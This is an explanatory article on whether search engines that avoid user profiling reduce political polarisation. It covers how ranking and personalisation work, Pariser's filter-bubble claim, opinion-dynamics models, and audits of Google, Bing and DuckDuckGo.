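# Can search engines that avoid user profiling reduce polarisation? Non-personalised ranking and the filter bubble

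## What does a search engine that avoids profiling leave out?

Google, the largest search engine, can rank pages differently for different people by using records of what each of them has searched for and clicked on. A few smaller engines, of which DuckDuckGo is the best known, say that they keep no such records. Their supporters recommend them mainly for privacy, but also argue that they should keep the views of conservatives and liberals closer together. Supporters reason that if an engine keeps showing people more of what they already click on, the two groups will end up reading different pages and their views will drift apart.

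The internet activist Eli Pariser named this danger the "filter bubble" in 2010. Search engines that avoid profiling take less out of the ranking than is suggested by the word "unfiltered", which DuckDuckGo has used to describe its own results.

### How an engine ranks pages, and what a user profile adds

Before anyone types a query, programs called crawlers follow links across the web and copy the pages they find into a searchable index. When a query comes in, the engine scores the indexed pages against it. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes the main steps. Software first interprets the words, so that a search for changing a laptop's brightness also finds a manual that uses the word "adjusting". It then looks for pages with matching text and favours those with signs of quality, such as links from other prominent sites. Among pages that are otherwise about equal,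 it favours those that load well on a phone. The weight of each factor depends on the query, so freshness counts for much more in a search for news than in a search for a dictionary definition.

None of this requires any knowledge of the person asking. Personalisation adds a step that uses a profile of the user, meaning whatever the service stores or infers about one person, such as past searches, clicks, interests and account details. Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011) distinguished between "pattern", the sites someone usually visits for a given topic, and "preference", the topics that interest them, both of which the company took from past queries and clicks. An apple farmer who often read about varieties and growing techniques would be more likely to see results about the fruit than the computer company. The textbook *Search User Interfaces* gives the query "jets" as another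 example, since an aircraft engineer and a New York football fan want different results.

Much of search personalisation depends on which results a user clicks. In December 2009, the journalist Danny Sullivan explained in Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results* that someone who keeps clicking on Amazon's links will start to see Amazon ranked higher, while a Barnes & Noble customer will see that shop ranked higher instead. The boost will not put Amazon at the top of a search for a plumber, however often the person shops there. It matters when a site is already on the edge of the first page and a small boost is enough to move it on.

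Google does not publish its formula, but a toy version captures the idea:

score = base(page, query, context) + λ × fit(page, user profile)

The base score covers everything described above, and λ sets how much the profile counts. In the plumber case, Amazon's base score is so low that no reasonable λ could make it rank well. When two pages nearly tie, even a tiny λ decides their order. Non-personalised ranking sets λ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, including the context.

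Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists the data that Google can use to profile a user: age, gender, home and work addresses, saved items and likes, activity on Google's other sites and apps, and data from outside services that the user has linked to the account. The personalisation setting also affects AI-written answers. But Google tells users that it personalises only some results, sometimes by moving a single link and sometimes by moving a whole block, such as videos above web pages. Google notes at the foot of the page whether it has personalised the results, and a "Try without" link shows the list with personalisation off. The two versions sometimes look the same.

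### Why two people see different results

When two people type the same words and get different lists, the user profile is one of three possible causes. An engine that keeps no profile does not remove the other two.

Contextual signals are information that comes with the search request and needs no stored profile. Rough location is the most important, followed by language and device type. A search for "football" brings up the Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London, whoever is searching.

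Results also vary by chance. Google tells users that time may be one of the biggest reasons why results differ between people, since its index takes in new pages within minutes. Ranking changes reach its data centres at different times, so two simultaneous searches can run on different versions of the system. The company also runs hundreds of thousands of experiments a year, so one neighbour may be in a test group while another is not.

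A person's most recent searches are hard to classify as either profile or context. Google treats them as context and keeps using them when personalisation is off. Sullivan showed the effect in 2009 by searching for "spain" and then for "travel". Google labelled the second results page as customised, almost certainly because of the first query. This requires no long-term record of anyone's interests, but the results still depend on what the person has just been doing, so somebody who spends an evening searching on one side of an argument could notice the effect.

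Chance variation makes two people's search results differ without pushing either person steadily in one direction, so it is unlikely to create a filter bubble. Location could have more effect because people who live near each other often vote alike. An engine that tailored political results to location could show different things to left-leaning and right-leaning areas without using any user profiles. Switching to an engine that avoids profiling but still uses location would not prevent this.

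### From Google's experiment to Pariser's claim

Google began with profiles that people filled in themselves. Google (2004) announced a test on 29 March in which users chose their interests from a list and moved a slider to set how strongly those interests affected the results, which in effect let them set λ. Music fans and outdoor types would get different pages for "bass". Fifteen months later, Google (2005) used the same example for Personalized Search, which instead worked out from an account's search history whether its owner meant the instrument or the fish. People still had to sign up for it.

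On 4 December 2009, Google extended personal results to everybody, including people without an account, unless they opted out. For signed-out users, the company tied up to 180 days of queries and clicks to a cookie, a small file in the browser, as eWeek reported at the time. These users could delete the record but not view it. In his article on the change, Sullivan asked whether a conservative would eventually see only conservative sites if Google rewarded the sites people like. Johanna Wright, a product manager at Google, answered that the company wanted results "skewed to the user" without making the rest of the web unavailable. Google would not tell Sullivan what share of searches it personalised, or how many links on a page it changed.

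Pariser, then board president of the campaign group MoveOn.org, was astonished when he read Google's announcement. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he recalled that he and a friend tried a search and got results that were "almost entirely different". In Parramore's *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet* (2010), he defined the filter bubble as a personal ecosystem of information that algorithms have catered to who they think you are. His book *The Filter Bubble* was published in May 2011.

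Pariser's best-known example dates from the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when he asked two friends to search for "BP". One saw investment information, and her first page had nothing on the spill except an advertisement by BP. The other saw news about the spill. In an excerpt from his book in the magazine GOOD, Pariser concluded, "There is no standard Google result anymore." He then applied the argument to politics. Scientists and activists might get opposite answers about stem cells, and an environmentalist and an oil executive might get different evidence on climate change. In his view, democracy needs shared facts but would get "parallel but separate universes" instead.

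The BP comparison is weak evidence. It involved two people and one query during a fast-moving news story, and Pariser only presumed that past searches explained the difference. Google also reported about 180 million results to one friend and 139 million to the other. Re-ordering a list does not change how many pages match, so the gap may mean that different servers or versions of the index answered the two searches. Both friends were, in his description, educated, left-leaning women from the Northeast, so party did not explain the difference in their results. Pariser's suggestion that the results would differ even more for an elderly Republican in Texas is a guess. The "57 signals" that an engineer told him Google tracked for each user add little support, since they reportedly included contextual information such as the type of computer and the searcher's location.

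Pariser wanted engineers to build civic importance into the code, so that everyone who searched for BP in 2010, including investors, would see results about the spill. He did not recommend going back to one ranking for all, and told Parramore that the amount of information made a return to an unpersonalised world impossible. The idea that people can escape the bubble by changing search engine comes more from the companies that offer the alternative than from Pariser.

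Google has denied the charge from the start. Amit Singhal, a senior engineer, wrote in the company's 2011 post that personalisation was not about making results look like "your reflection in a mirror", and that Google could not even say with confidence that a given reader preferred the *New York Times* to the *Wall Street Journal*. Search Engine Roundtable (2018) reported that Sullivan, who had by then joined Google, described personalisation there as "very light" and said location and language mattered far more. Google now says its systems are not designed to infer anyone's political affiliation. That may well be true, but a system that boosts the sites a person visits often will boost partisan sites if that person reads them, without having to infer how the person votes. Researchers have to measure whether this happens to any noticeable degree.

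### What the profile-free engines withhold, and what they still use

DuckDuckGo, an American company founded in 2008, gives the fullest public account of what it leaves out. Its *Privacy Policy* commits the company not to save search history or store IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices' internet connections) or other unique identifiers alongside searches. Without these records, it cannot link one person's queries together to build a user profile.

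DuckDuckGo does use contextual signals. A visitor's device automatically sends its IP address, browser type and language, which DuckDuckGo uses temporarily to deliver the page. For local searches, it estimates the visitor's location from the IP address, then discards both the address and the estimate. The estimate can be hundreds of miles out, so DuckDuckGo offers a more precise option, in which code running in the visitor's browser sends a random point near the true location. Two people who search for restaurants in different cities will therefore get different lists, even though DuckDuckGo has no profile of either.

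DuckDuckGo (2023) states, in a disclosure required by European Union rules, that most of its ordinary links and images come from Microsoft's Bing. It adds material from its own crawler and from specialist sources such as Wikipedia, and says that any ranking signals it applies itself ignore the political leaning of websites. Requests to Bing go through DuckDuckGo's servers without identifiers, so partners see them as coming from the company and not from its users, according to DuckDuckGo. This should stop Bing from tailoring results to the individual, but it doesn't change how Bing ranks sites in general. A person who moves from Bing to DuckDuckGo to avoid profiling therefore still sees much of the same underlying ranking.

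Startpage, based in the Netherlands, does something similar with Google. Its chief executive, Robert Beens, has said that the company does not set cookies, store searches or IP addresses, or profile its users, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its results come from Google, though a news tab has drawn on Bing. Of these engines, Startpage is probably the closest to Google with λ set to zero.

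Brave Search relies mainly on its own index. According to Brave's *Anonymous local results*, users who want local results can choose to let the engine filter by IP address, which Brave says it neither stores nor shares. The British engine Mojeek also crawls the web itself, and the French engine Qwant has combined its own index with results from Bing. Both advertise that they do not track their users.

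These differences complicate any comparison. Switching from Google to Startpage removes the profile and changes little else, but switching to Mojeek also changes the index and the ranking method. If someone who switches to Mojeek then reads different political news, the missing profile may have played no part.

Privacy also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same list. DuckDuckGo has claimed to offer both: besides its privacy policy, its spokesman Davis told TechNewsWorld that it gives "unfiltered" results to all users, whatever their browser settings. But its restaurant searches, though private, still vary by location. Conversely, a Google user who turns off Personalized Recommendations stops the profile from shaping the results, but the search history stays in the account unless the user deletes it separately. Someone who worries only about the filter bubble, and not about surveillance,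 can therefore get non-personalised ranking without leaving Google.

### What would have to be true for the remedy to work

Polarisation means groups moving apart, and researchers distinguish three kinds. Ideological polarisation is a widening gap in policy opinions, such as on taxes or immigration. Affective polarisation means each side likes and trusts the other less, even if their policies have not changed. Factual polarisation is a widening gap in beliefs about facts, such as whether vaccines cause autism (they do not), which was one of Pariser's examples. The three can change separately, so two parties may agree on the facts of climate change yet dislike each other more every year. Pariser's argument is strongest on facts and on exposure to opposing opinions, and it deals much less with dislike.

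Polarisation also involves division between groups. If personalisation shows an aircraft engineer and a football fan different pages, this does not divide political camps.

No published trial appears to have assigned people to non-personalised search and then measured polarisation of any kind. The case for the remedy therefore has to rest on four separate links:

1. Results differ from person to person because of the user profile, and not merely because of location, timing or the server that happened to answer.
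2. Those differences follow politics, so that people on the left and people on the right get systematically different pages on the same subject.
3. The pages, and the order in which they appear, change what people think or feel. People who arrive with settled views, or who never click on the political results, may not budge.
4. Taking the personal ranking away undoes the change.

The fourth link does not follow from the other three. A ranking could push two groups apart over several years, and they could stay apart after the ranking is gone, because by then each group has its own favourite sites and its own ways of wording searches.

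## In theory, would showing everyone the same results bring opinions together?

Even if personalised ranking shows people on the left and right different political pages, giving everyone the same list would not necessarily bring their opinions closer. That depends on what is on the list and how readers respond to pages they disagree with. Some simple arithmetic helps separate these two factors.

### Two groups and four sets of results

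Put opinions about some policy on a scale from −1 to +1, and give every web page a slant on the same scale. One group of readers starts at −0.4 and the other at +0.4, so the gap between them, their ideological polarisation, is 0.80. After each round of searching, every reader moves 10% of the way towards the average slant of what they read:

new opinion = 0.9 × old opinion + 0.1 × average slant

The last column of the table gives the gap that the groups would approach if they went on reading the same mix for ever.

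| What the groups read | Slant (left group, right group) | New opinions | Gap after one round | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised results | −0.8, +0.8 | −0.44, +0.44 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| One balanced list | 0, 0 | −0.36, +0.36 | 0.72 | 0 |
| One list slanted to the right | +0.6, +0.6 | −0.30, +0.42 | 0.72 | 0 |
| No profile, but different queries | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.41, +0.41 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

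In every row, the gap moves 10% of the way towards the difference in slant between the two groups' reading. It therefore widens only if the pages are further apart than the people are. Personalised results at −0.3 and +0.3 would narrow the gap to 0.78, even though each group would be reading its own side. In this model, personalised ranking drives people apart only if it serves them pages more extreme than their own views.

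In the bottom row, the engine keeps no profile and gives the same results to anyone who types the same words. But the two groups word their queries differently, so each gets pages that suit it. The gap still grows, though more slowly than with personalised results. A later section covers the evidence on how often real searchers do this.

The two shared lists reduce disagreement by the same amount, but they change readers' views differently. Suppose the question is factual and the correct answer lies at −0.4, where the left group starts. After one round with the slanted list, the left group has moved away from the correct answer to −0.30, and the right group has moved further from it, to +0.42. The gap has shrunk, but both groups are worse informed. If they keep reading the slanted list, they will end up in complete agreement at +0.6. The balanced list would also draw the left group away from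 the correct answer, towards 0. Both lists would look successful if a researcher measured only the gap.

### When readers discount what they dislike

The calculation so far assumes that readers accept whatever they read, which favours non-personalised ranking. A list with an average slant of 0 can be made up of strongly slanted pages. Suppose half of its pages are at −0.8 and half at +0.8, and readers give full weight to their own side's pages and less to the other's. If they count the opposing pages half as much, the right-hand group in effect reads a list at about +0.27, and the gap between the groups shrinks only from 0.80 to 0.77. If they count them a third as much, the gap stays at 0.80, and below a third it grows. If they ignore the opposing pages, whether by dismissing them after reading or by never clicking on them, the groups end up 0.88 apart, the same gap as under personalised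 ranking.

Psychologists call the habit of accepting welcome evidence and picking holes in the rest "biased assimilation". In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides came away with more extreme opinions. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this into a formula. Let x, between 0 and 1, be a reader's degree of support for one side, and let s be the average support for that side in everything they read. The weight w says how firmly readers hold on to their present opinion, and b says how biased they are:

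new x = (w·x + x^b·s) / (w + x^b·s + (1 − x)^b·(1 − s))

With b = 0 and w = 9, this is the toy model on a different scale. As b rises, evidence for a side has less effect on readers who give that side little support.

The long-run outcome depends on whether b is above or below 1. If b is below 1, readers settle at a point that depends on b and the mix of sources, wherever they started. Two equally biased groups who read the same list will therefore meet, though a slanted list brings them to a point more extreme than the list itself. If b is above 1, that point becomes a tipping point, and readers who start above it drift to one extreme while those who start below it drift to the other. For a balanced list, the tipping point is in the middle, so the two groups in the toy model would move to opposite extremes while reading identical pages.

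A slanted list can do better at uniting such people. With b = 2 and the list at +0.6, the tipping point falls to 0.2 on the formula's scale. The two groups start above it, at 0.3 and 0.7, so both finish at the far right. People who recommend shared results are unlikely to want this kind of agreement.

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to contradict the first row of the table. Dandekar and colleagues proved that if people simply average their opinions with those of their contacts, disagreement cannot rise, however strongly people prefer like-minded contacts. But their index counts only disagreement between people who are linked. In the personalised case, each group moves closer to its own pages, while the two groups, which are not linked, move apart. They acknowledge that an index covering every pair of people can rise under plain averaging. Anyone who cites the theorem to show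 that selective reading is harmless without biased readers should say which measure of disagreement they are using.

In the paper's simplified setting, whether personalisation polarises users also depends on the algorithm. One that recommends whatever is most relevant to the user overall always polarises. Two others, which pick a random item the user liked and recommend a similar one, polarise only if users are biased.

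The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes later models that add a backfire effect, in which unwelcome opinions push people away. If the left-hand group in the toy model moved 10% away from the list at +0.6 and the right-hand group moved towards it, the gap would reach 0.92, which is wider than with personalised results.

### How everyone's clicks shape a shared list

In the toy model, the model's inventor chooses the list's slant, but a real ranking partly reflects what earlier users did. An engine that pools everyone's clicks into one ranking needs no user profiles, but its results still depend on who clicks and how often.

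Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, modelled a search on a question with one right answer, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each website gives one of two answers and is more likely to be right than wrong. People arrive one at a time, type the same query and click once. Each has a hunch about the answer and an impression, usually correct, of which answer most sites give. People differ in how much they want to see their hunch confirmed. The chance that someone clicks on a site is proportional to its ranking score times its appeal to that person, and every click raises the site's score for the next person. People infer nothing from the order of the results.

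This has a strange consequence, which the paper calls the "advantage of the fewer". Suppose that 100 people search among 20 sites, of which 4 give one answer and 16 give the other. Of these people, 40 want the first answer, 40 want the second, and 20 will click on whatever is near the top. The first group gives each of its 4 sites ten clicks, while the second gives each of its 16 sites only two or three. The 4 sites rise to the top and collect most of the remaining 20 people. So an answer that only a fifth of the sites give can attract more than half of the traffic because so few sites give it. This can help a neglected truth as easily as a false rumour, though the paper emphasises false rumours.

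Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, tested the idea on 786 people, using pictures of cats and dogs instead of news. Each participant chose one of 20 pictures from a vertical list that began with the cats on top. When the list was reordered by popularity, dog pictures drew 71% of the clicks if there were 3 of them but only 53% if there were 17. When the order stayed fixed, the pattern was the expected one, with 3 dog pictures drawing 27% and 17 drawing 44%. Only about a hundred people used each version of the list, and more than half of all participants called themselves dog people, so the exact figures partly reflect chance. The reversal under popularity ranking is still large, and the participants had no political motive to produce it.

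To model personalisation, Germano and Sobbrio split searchers into two groups with separate rankings, and let the engine discount the other group's clicks by anything from nothing to 100%. They proved that when the groups are the same size, a larger discount widens the gap between the groups' chances of reading a site that gives the majority answer. They call this belief polarisation, and it is the formal result most favourable to non-personalised search. But the groups differ in how much they want their hunches confirmed, so they are closer to stubborn and open-minded people than to left and right. The result also concerns what people click on, and Germano and Sobbrio assume that they absorb it.

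Whether a shared ranking is better for accuracy than a personalised one depends on the searchers and the sites. A shared ranking does better if most people can tell what the majority of sites report and don't much mind having their hunches contradicted, because their clicks are then useful to everybody else. Personalised rankings can do better if people care a lot about having their hunches confirmed and most sites are right, because a shared popularity ranking then moves the few wrong sites up. Under these conditions, a random order can also beat popularity ranking.

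### An active minority in a ranking for all

People also differ in how much they do after clicking. In a simple example, 100 readers choose among ten articles, eight moderate and two extreme. Eighty moderate readers spread themselves evenly over the moderate articles, and twenty committed readers over the extreme ones. Every article gets ten clicks, so ranking by clicks alone produces a tie. If a click counts for one point and a "like" for ten more, and 30% of moderate readers and 50% of committed readers like what they read, each moderate article scores 40 and each extreme one scores 60. The extreme articles then take the top two places on the list everyone sees, even though only a fifth of the readers clicked on them and the engine used no profiles.

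The liking rates in this example are close to real ones. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, asked 432 Americans to choose a news story from a list and say whether they would like or share it. About half of those at either extreme said they would, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

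*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how a social media platform's ranking affects what a whole population reads. When the ranking counts only clicks, what people read clusters around the truth. As the platform gives more weight to likes and shares, reading shifts towards two extremes and away from the truth, even though everyone sees the same list. Adding personalisation makes what left and right read diverge further but has no effect on misinformation, so in this model removing it would eliminate only some of the polarisation in what people read.

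A second experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues is closer to search because it presented its lists as "results of a search". They assigned 1,534 people to one of two kinds of evolving list, each with ten stories about the same event. One was a shared ranking that counted only clicks. The other kept separate rankings for left, centre and right, and gave likes and shares a hundred times the weight of a click. In the shared ranking, centrist stories rose to an average position of 2.4. In the personalised ranking for right-leaning readers, far-right stories averaged 3.2 and centrist stories fell to 5.5. Readers on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme stories from their own side when the ranking was personalised than when it was shared.

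This is encouraging for non-personalised ranking, but the experiment changed two things at once, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from personalisation. The researchers' simulations, which varied the two separately, suggest that personalisation did more than the other change to separate what left-wing and right-wing users clicked on. In those simulations, rewarding likes and shares also raised extremism when everyone saw the same ranking.

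Search engines have no "like" button, so this carries over only in part. Links and clicks could have a similar effect if committed people link to and visit political pages more often than others do. Dropping user profiles would not correct for that. DuckDuckGo, for instance, would inherit any such lean in Bing's ranking.

### What the models cannot settle

None of these models can show how big the effects are in real life. The toy model's 10% step is invented, and the model treats search as the readers' only source. If search supplied a tenth of their political reading and the rest stayed the same, switching from personalised results to a balanced list would change the gap by 0.016 after one round instead of 0.16. The change would be in the same direction but hard to detect in a survey.

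The ranking models also cover what people click on but not how it changes their beliefs. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reflect beliefs only if people move towards what they read, which may not happen under biased assimilation. Research on ranking and research on biased assimilation each leave out what the other covers, and a model combining them could predict harm from shared results where the ranking models predict a benefit. The ranking models give no direct prediction about affective polarisation either, because a position on a scale does not measure how much the two sides dislike each other.

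Other assumptions matter for search in particular. Germano and Sobbrio assume that all searchers type the same query and search only once, which rules out the bottom row of the table. They also assume that searchers are naive, and note that people who knew how the ranking worked and could watch it change would probably work out the right answer eventually.

Ordinary trials may not be able to fill these gaps. If researchers change the ranking for a few thousand people, everyone else's clicks still feed the system, so the loop that these models describe barely changes. *Ranking for engagement* gives this as one reason why trials on Facebook in 2020 changed what people saw without measurably changing their attitudes. Another is that the trials lasted only three months. The paper instead uses surveys taken before and after Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. After that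 change, Italians who got their political information online and Americans who used Facebook became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, relative to people who did not. But the same update also made the feed more personalised, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of personal ranking from the effect of rewarding engagement.

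## Do two people who type the same words see different results?

They often do, but the differences may come from location, timing or chance rather than the user profile. Since 2012, researchers have tried to separate these causes with audits, in which they send controlled queries to a search engine or collect the results that real users get.

### How an audit separates personalisation from noise

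Many later audits build on the work of a group at Northeastern University, which published its first audit in 2013. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) describe an extended version in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. To test whether Google takes account of gender, for example, they opened one male account, one labelled "other" and two female ones, and sent the same queries from all four at the same moment. The two female accounts had the same age, browser and history, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The male account's results differed from those of either female account no more than the two female accounts' results differed from each other, so the researchers found no effect of gender.

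Comparing twins measures the noise, but heavy noise can still hide a small effect, so the team also reduced it. They sent every query to one fixed Google address to rule out differences between data centres, and from neighbouring IP addresses to rule out the effect of location. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because Google let one search influence the next, as Sullivan had noticed in 2009. A search for "touring" straight after one for "test" brought up pages about Turing tests, and on average only seven of its ten links matched those of a browser that had searched for "touring" alone. The effect vanished after ten minutes, and Bing and DuckDuckGo did not show it at the time.

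Researchers can give bots invented histories and change one feature at a time, but they cannot vary a real user's years of records. Audits of real users therefore also run each person's query on a control without that person's profile, such as a new account or a private browser window, and compare the two results pages. This shows how much the profile as a whole affects the results, but not which part of it is responsible.

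### Scoring the difference between two lists

The simplest score, the Jaccard index, divides the number of links that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. Two lists of ten that share nine links score 9/11, or 0.82. The index ignores order, which is a serious limitation because people click on the top links far more than on the rest.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that researchers use it widely to compare search engines. It works even when two lists share only some of their items, or when only the top of each list is known. To calculate it, compare the top link of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be the share of those links that the lists have in common at each step. Then:

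RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + p³·A₄ + …)

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls as the reader moves down the page. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Audits usually report the difference between two lists as D = 1 − RBO.

*Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) sets p at 0.7, which gives the first three steps weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147. Suppose two people get the same ten links with the top two swapped. A₁, the overlap at the first step, drops from 1 to 0 and every later A stays at 1, so D, the difference between the two lists, is 0.3. If the ninth and tenth links are swapped instead, only A₉ changes, from 1 to 8/9. Its weight is 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or about 0.017, so D is about 0.002. Swapping the second and third links gives a D of about 0.1. If one person's top link is missing from the other's list and the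 rest is the same, D is about 0.5.

### What Hannák and colleagues found

Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Americans with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person's browser ran 80 searches, and two newly made accounts ran the same searches at the same time. After allowing for noise, the researchers attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalisation. That is slightly more than one link on a Google page of ten, and links near the bottom were more likely to differ than those near the top. Politics was among the most affected subjects, and Bing's most personalised queries included "tax cuts", "abortion" and "obama".

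The figure for Google is rough. The volunteers' searches were unencrypted, and Google switched off some kinds of personalisation for such searches, so the true figure may be higher. But the control accounts used encrypted searches, and a pilot test showed that encryption alone changed the results slightly, which inflates the estimate.

When the researchers read through the most personalised pages from Google, most of the differences were due to location, such as which branch of a shop appeared. All the volunteers' searches reached Google through the same IP address, so Google presumably knew their locations from their accounts or cookies. A stored location is part of a user profile, but it is very different from a record of someone's politics.

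The team then used bots to look for the cause. For 30 days, the bots searched, clicked or browsed like members of different age, income, education and ethnic groups, and then ran 120 test queries. Being logged in to Google changed the order of results by about two places, compared with a browser that kept no cookies. Location changed an average of about half a link in every ten on Google (Jaccard index 0.91). The search, click and browsing histories had no measurable effect.

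One of these tests resembled the situation Pariser feared. Each of ten accounts had a favourite news site and ran 24 news searches a day. One account, for example, clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top ten results. After a month, the favourite sites ranked on average no higher for these accounts than for one that never clicked on anything. This is hard to reconcile with the click-based boost that Sullivan described in 2009, unless the boost was very small or needed a longer history. Hannák and colleagues suggested that past searches might affect results only during the few minutes in which one search influences the next.

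They also tested DuckDuckGo as a baseline and got essentially identical results from ten American states. But they collected all their data in 2012 and 2013, and warned that search engines change their methods often.

### DuckDuckGo's test and the argument with Google

*Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018), a study by Google's rival DuckDuckGo, reached the much more alarming conclusion that nobody could use Google and avoid its filter bubble. At nine in the evening, Eastern time, on 24 June 2018, 87 American volunteers searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first in a private window while logged out of Google, then in a normal one. Of the 76 who used desktop computers, 68% got a private-window page for "gun control" that nobody else got. The figure was 57% for "immigration" and 92% for "vaccinations". Bach (2018) reported the finding in Fortune, in *Google's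 'Filter Bubble' Can Manipulate Your Search Results, Study Suggests*.

DuckDuckGo had an interest in this result because it competes with Google by promising not to track people. That does not make the data wrong, and the company published both the data and its code. However, the test did not compare identical users searching at the same time, so we cannot tell how much the pages would have differed by chance.

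DuckDuckGo could easily have found that most people got unique pages, because it counted two pages as different if anything in their lists of links or their news and video boxes differed. Swapping the ninth and tenth links, a change of 0.002 on the RBO scale, counted as much as replacing every link. Suppose that ten places on a page each switch at random between two versions, regardless of who is searching. There are then 1,024 possible pages, and about 93% of 76 people would get one that nobody else got. Chance could therefore have produced the 92% for "vaccinations", though this doesn't show that it did.

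Google objected that time and location also make results differ, and that the test had not controlled for them effectively. DuckDuckGo had everybody search at the same hour and replaced links to local sites with a placeholder. But a person's location can also change the order of national sites, which the placeholder does not correct. DuckDuckGo also dismissed Google's experiments as a cause of the differences, arguing that they would leave most people with the same page. That would be true of a single experiment, but less true of the many that Google runs at once.

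DuckDuckGo relied most on a comparison of private and normal browser windows. For "gun control", one person's private and normal results pages differed by about one change on average, while the private pages of two random people differed by nearly three. DuckDuckGo inferred that Google recognises people even in private windows, through their IP addresses and browser characteristics. But two windows on one computer also share a location and, probably, a data centre, which could also make their results similar. Results varied between people about as much in private windows as in normal ones. If stored profiles caused the variation, withholding the login and cookies should have reduced it, unless Google could still identify everybody.

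DuckDuckGo did not compare the results of people with different politics, and much of the variation it found was trivial. Of the 75 people who saw a video box for "immigration", 68 got the same three sources (*Today*, MSNBC and NBC News) in one of two orders.

### Audits of real users in Germany and the United States

In the five weeks before the German election of September 2017, volunteers let a browser plug-in search Google and Google News several times a day for the names of seven parties and their leading politicians. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) analysed more than eight million records from over 1,500 of these volunteers. They were self-selected, and many presumably came through the news site Spiegel Online, which publicised the project. A fault in an early version of the plug-in forced the researchers to discard about a third of the links from ordinary Google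 searches.

Krafft and colleagues distinguished personalisation from regionalisation, in which everyone in an area gets the same local pages. Their definition of personalisation also excluded sites the user had clicked on before, because the user had already chosen them. This definition is reasonable if the worry is about an algorithm choosing for people, but it leaves out the mechanism Sullivan described. Searches for a party's name also leave little room for a political slant, because they mostly bring up the party's own website and social media accounts.

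Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) used a better control in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they paid 187 Americans to install a browser extension that ran each search in a normal and a private window at the same time. The queries included "Donald Trump", "liberal" and "Russia", and the searches Google suggested for each. Both searches came from the same person in the same place, so location could not explain differences in the results. As DuckDuckGo argued, a private window may not remove all traces of identity, in which case this method underestimates personalisation.

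Robertson and colleagues called the amount of personalisation "relatively low". They used RBO with p set to 0.938 to match how often people click at each position. With this setting, a swap of the top two links scores only 0.06 instead of 0.3, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Damião and colleagues. Personalisation was 19% higher for people who were logged in to Google than for those who were not, and 38% higher on the day after the inauguration than four weeks later.

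Democrats and Republicans got about the same amount of personalisation. People with lukewarm opinions of Trump, on either side, got the most. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers measured how far each person's normal page was from their private one, and two people's pages could move equally far in opposite directions. Ruling that out requires scoring the political slant of the results.

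Robertson, Jiang and colleagues examined this kind of bias in a second audit, *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google search*, also with 187 participants. Damião and colleagues list that audit and the German one among the studies that found no significant personalisation by users' political profiles.

Google News may be different. In *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search*, Le, Maragh and colleagues (2019) scored the political leaning of the sites in news search results and found that Google tailored the results to users' politics. *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) calls this strong evidence of filter bubbles in political news. The 2019 study is the best evidence for Pariser's theory among these audits, but the experiment was short and covered one news service, and scores for whole sites don't measure the slant of individual articles.

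News may be more sensitive to personalisation because dozens of outlets can publish similar articles about the same event within hours. When the base scores of those articles nearly tie, a small boost for a user's preferred outlets would decide the order. None of these audits tested this explanation.

### Partisan bots in 25 American cities

*Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether search results depend on a user's politics. Matter and Hodler ran 150 bots in 25 cities, with two Democratic, two Republican and two non-partisan bots in each city. From October 2020 to February 2021, the partisan bots visited partisan websites every day and searched for phrases that politicians on their own side favoured. All 150 bots also searched every day for the same election terms, such as "illegal ballots" and "electoral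 vote", taken from Google's lists of trending searches. An earlier version, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), describes the set-up in detail.

The results differed a good deal. The average Jaccard index between two bots was 0.58, which means that they shared roughly six links out of eight. Each bot had its own mix of favourite sites, so the 0.58 combines the effects of location, history and chance. But the researchers also found that Google showed a site more often after a bot had visited it more often, even though the bots never logged in. Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect eight years earlier, perhaps because Google later changed or because their bots had only a month to build a history.

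The Republican and Democratic bots got results with about the same political slant, even though Google favoured the sites each bot had visited, so this favouring doesn't prove that Google creates filter bubbles. Most of the strongly partisan sites the bots read had no chance of reaching the first page for a popular election query, however often a bot had visited them. The visited sites that did rise in the results were large and relatively centrist.

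Bots in Democratic cities got more liberal results than bots in Republican cities, regardless of the party they were assigned, mainly because Google showed them local news sites. In the published version, Matter and Hodler report strong evidence that results were politically segregated between places, but only limited evidence of segregation between users in the same place.

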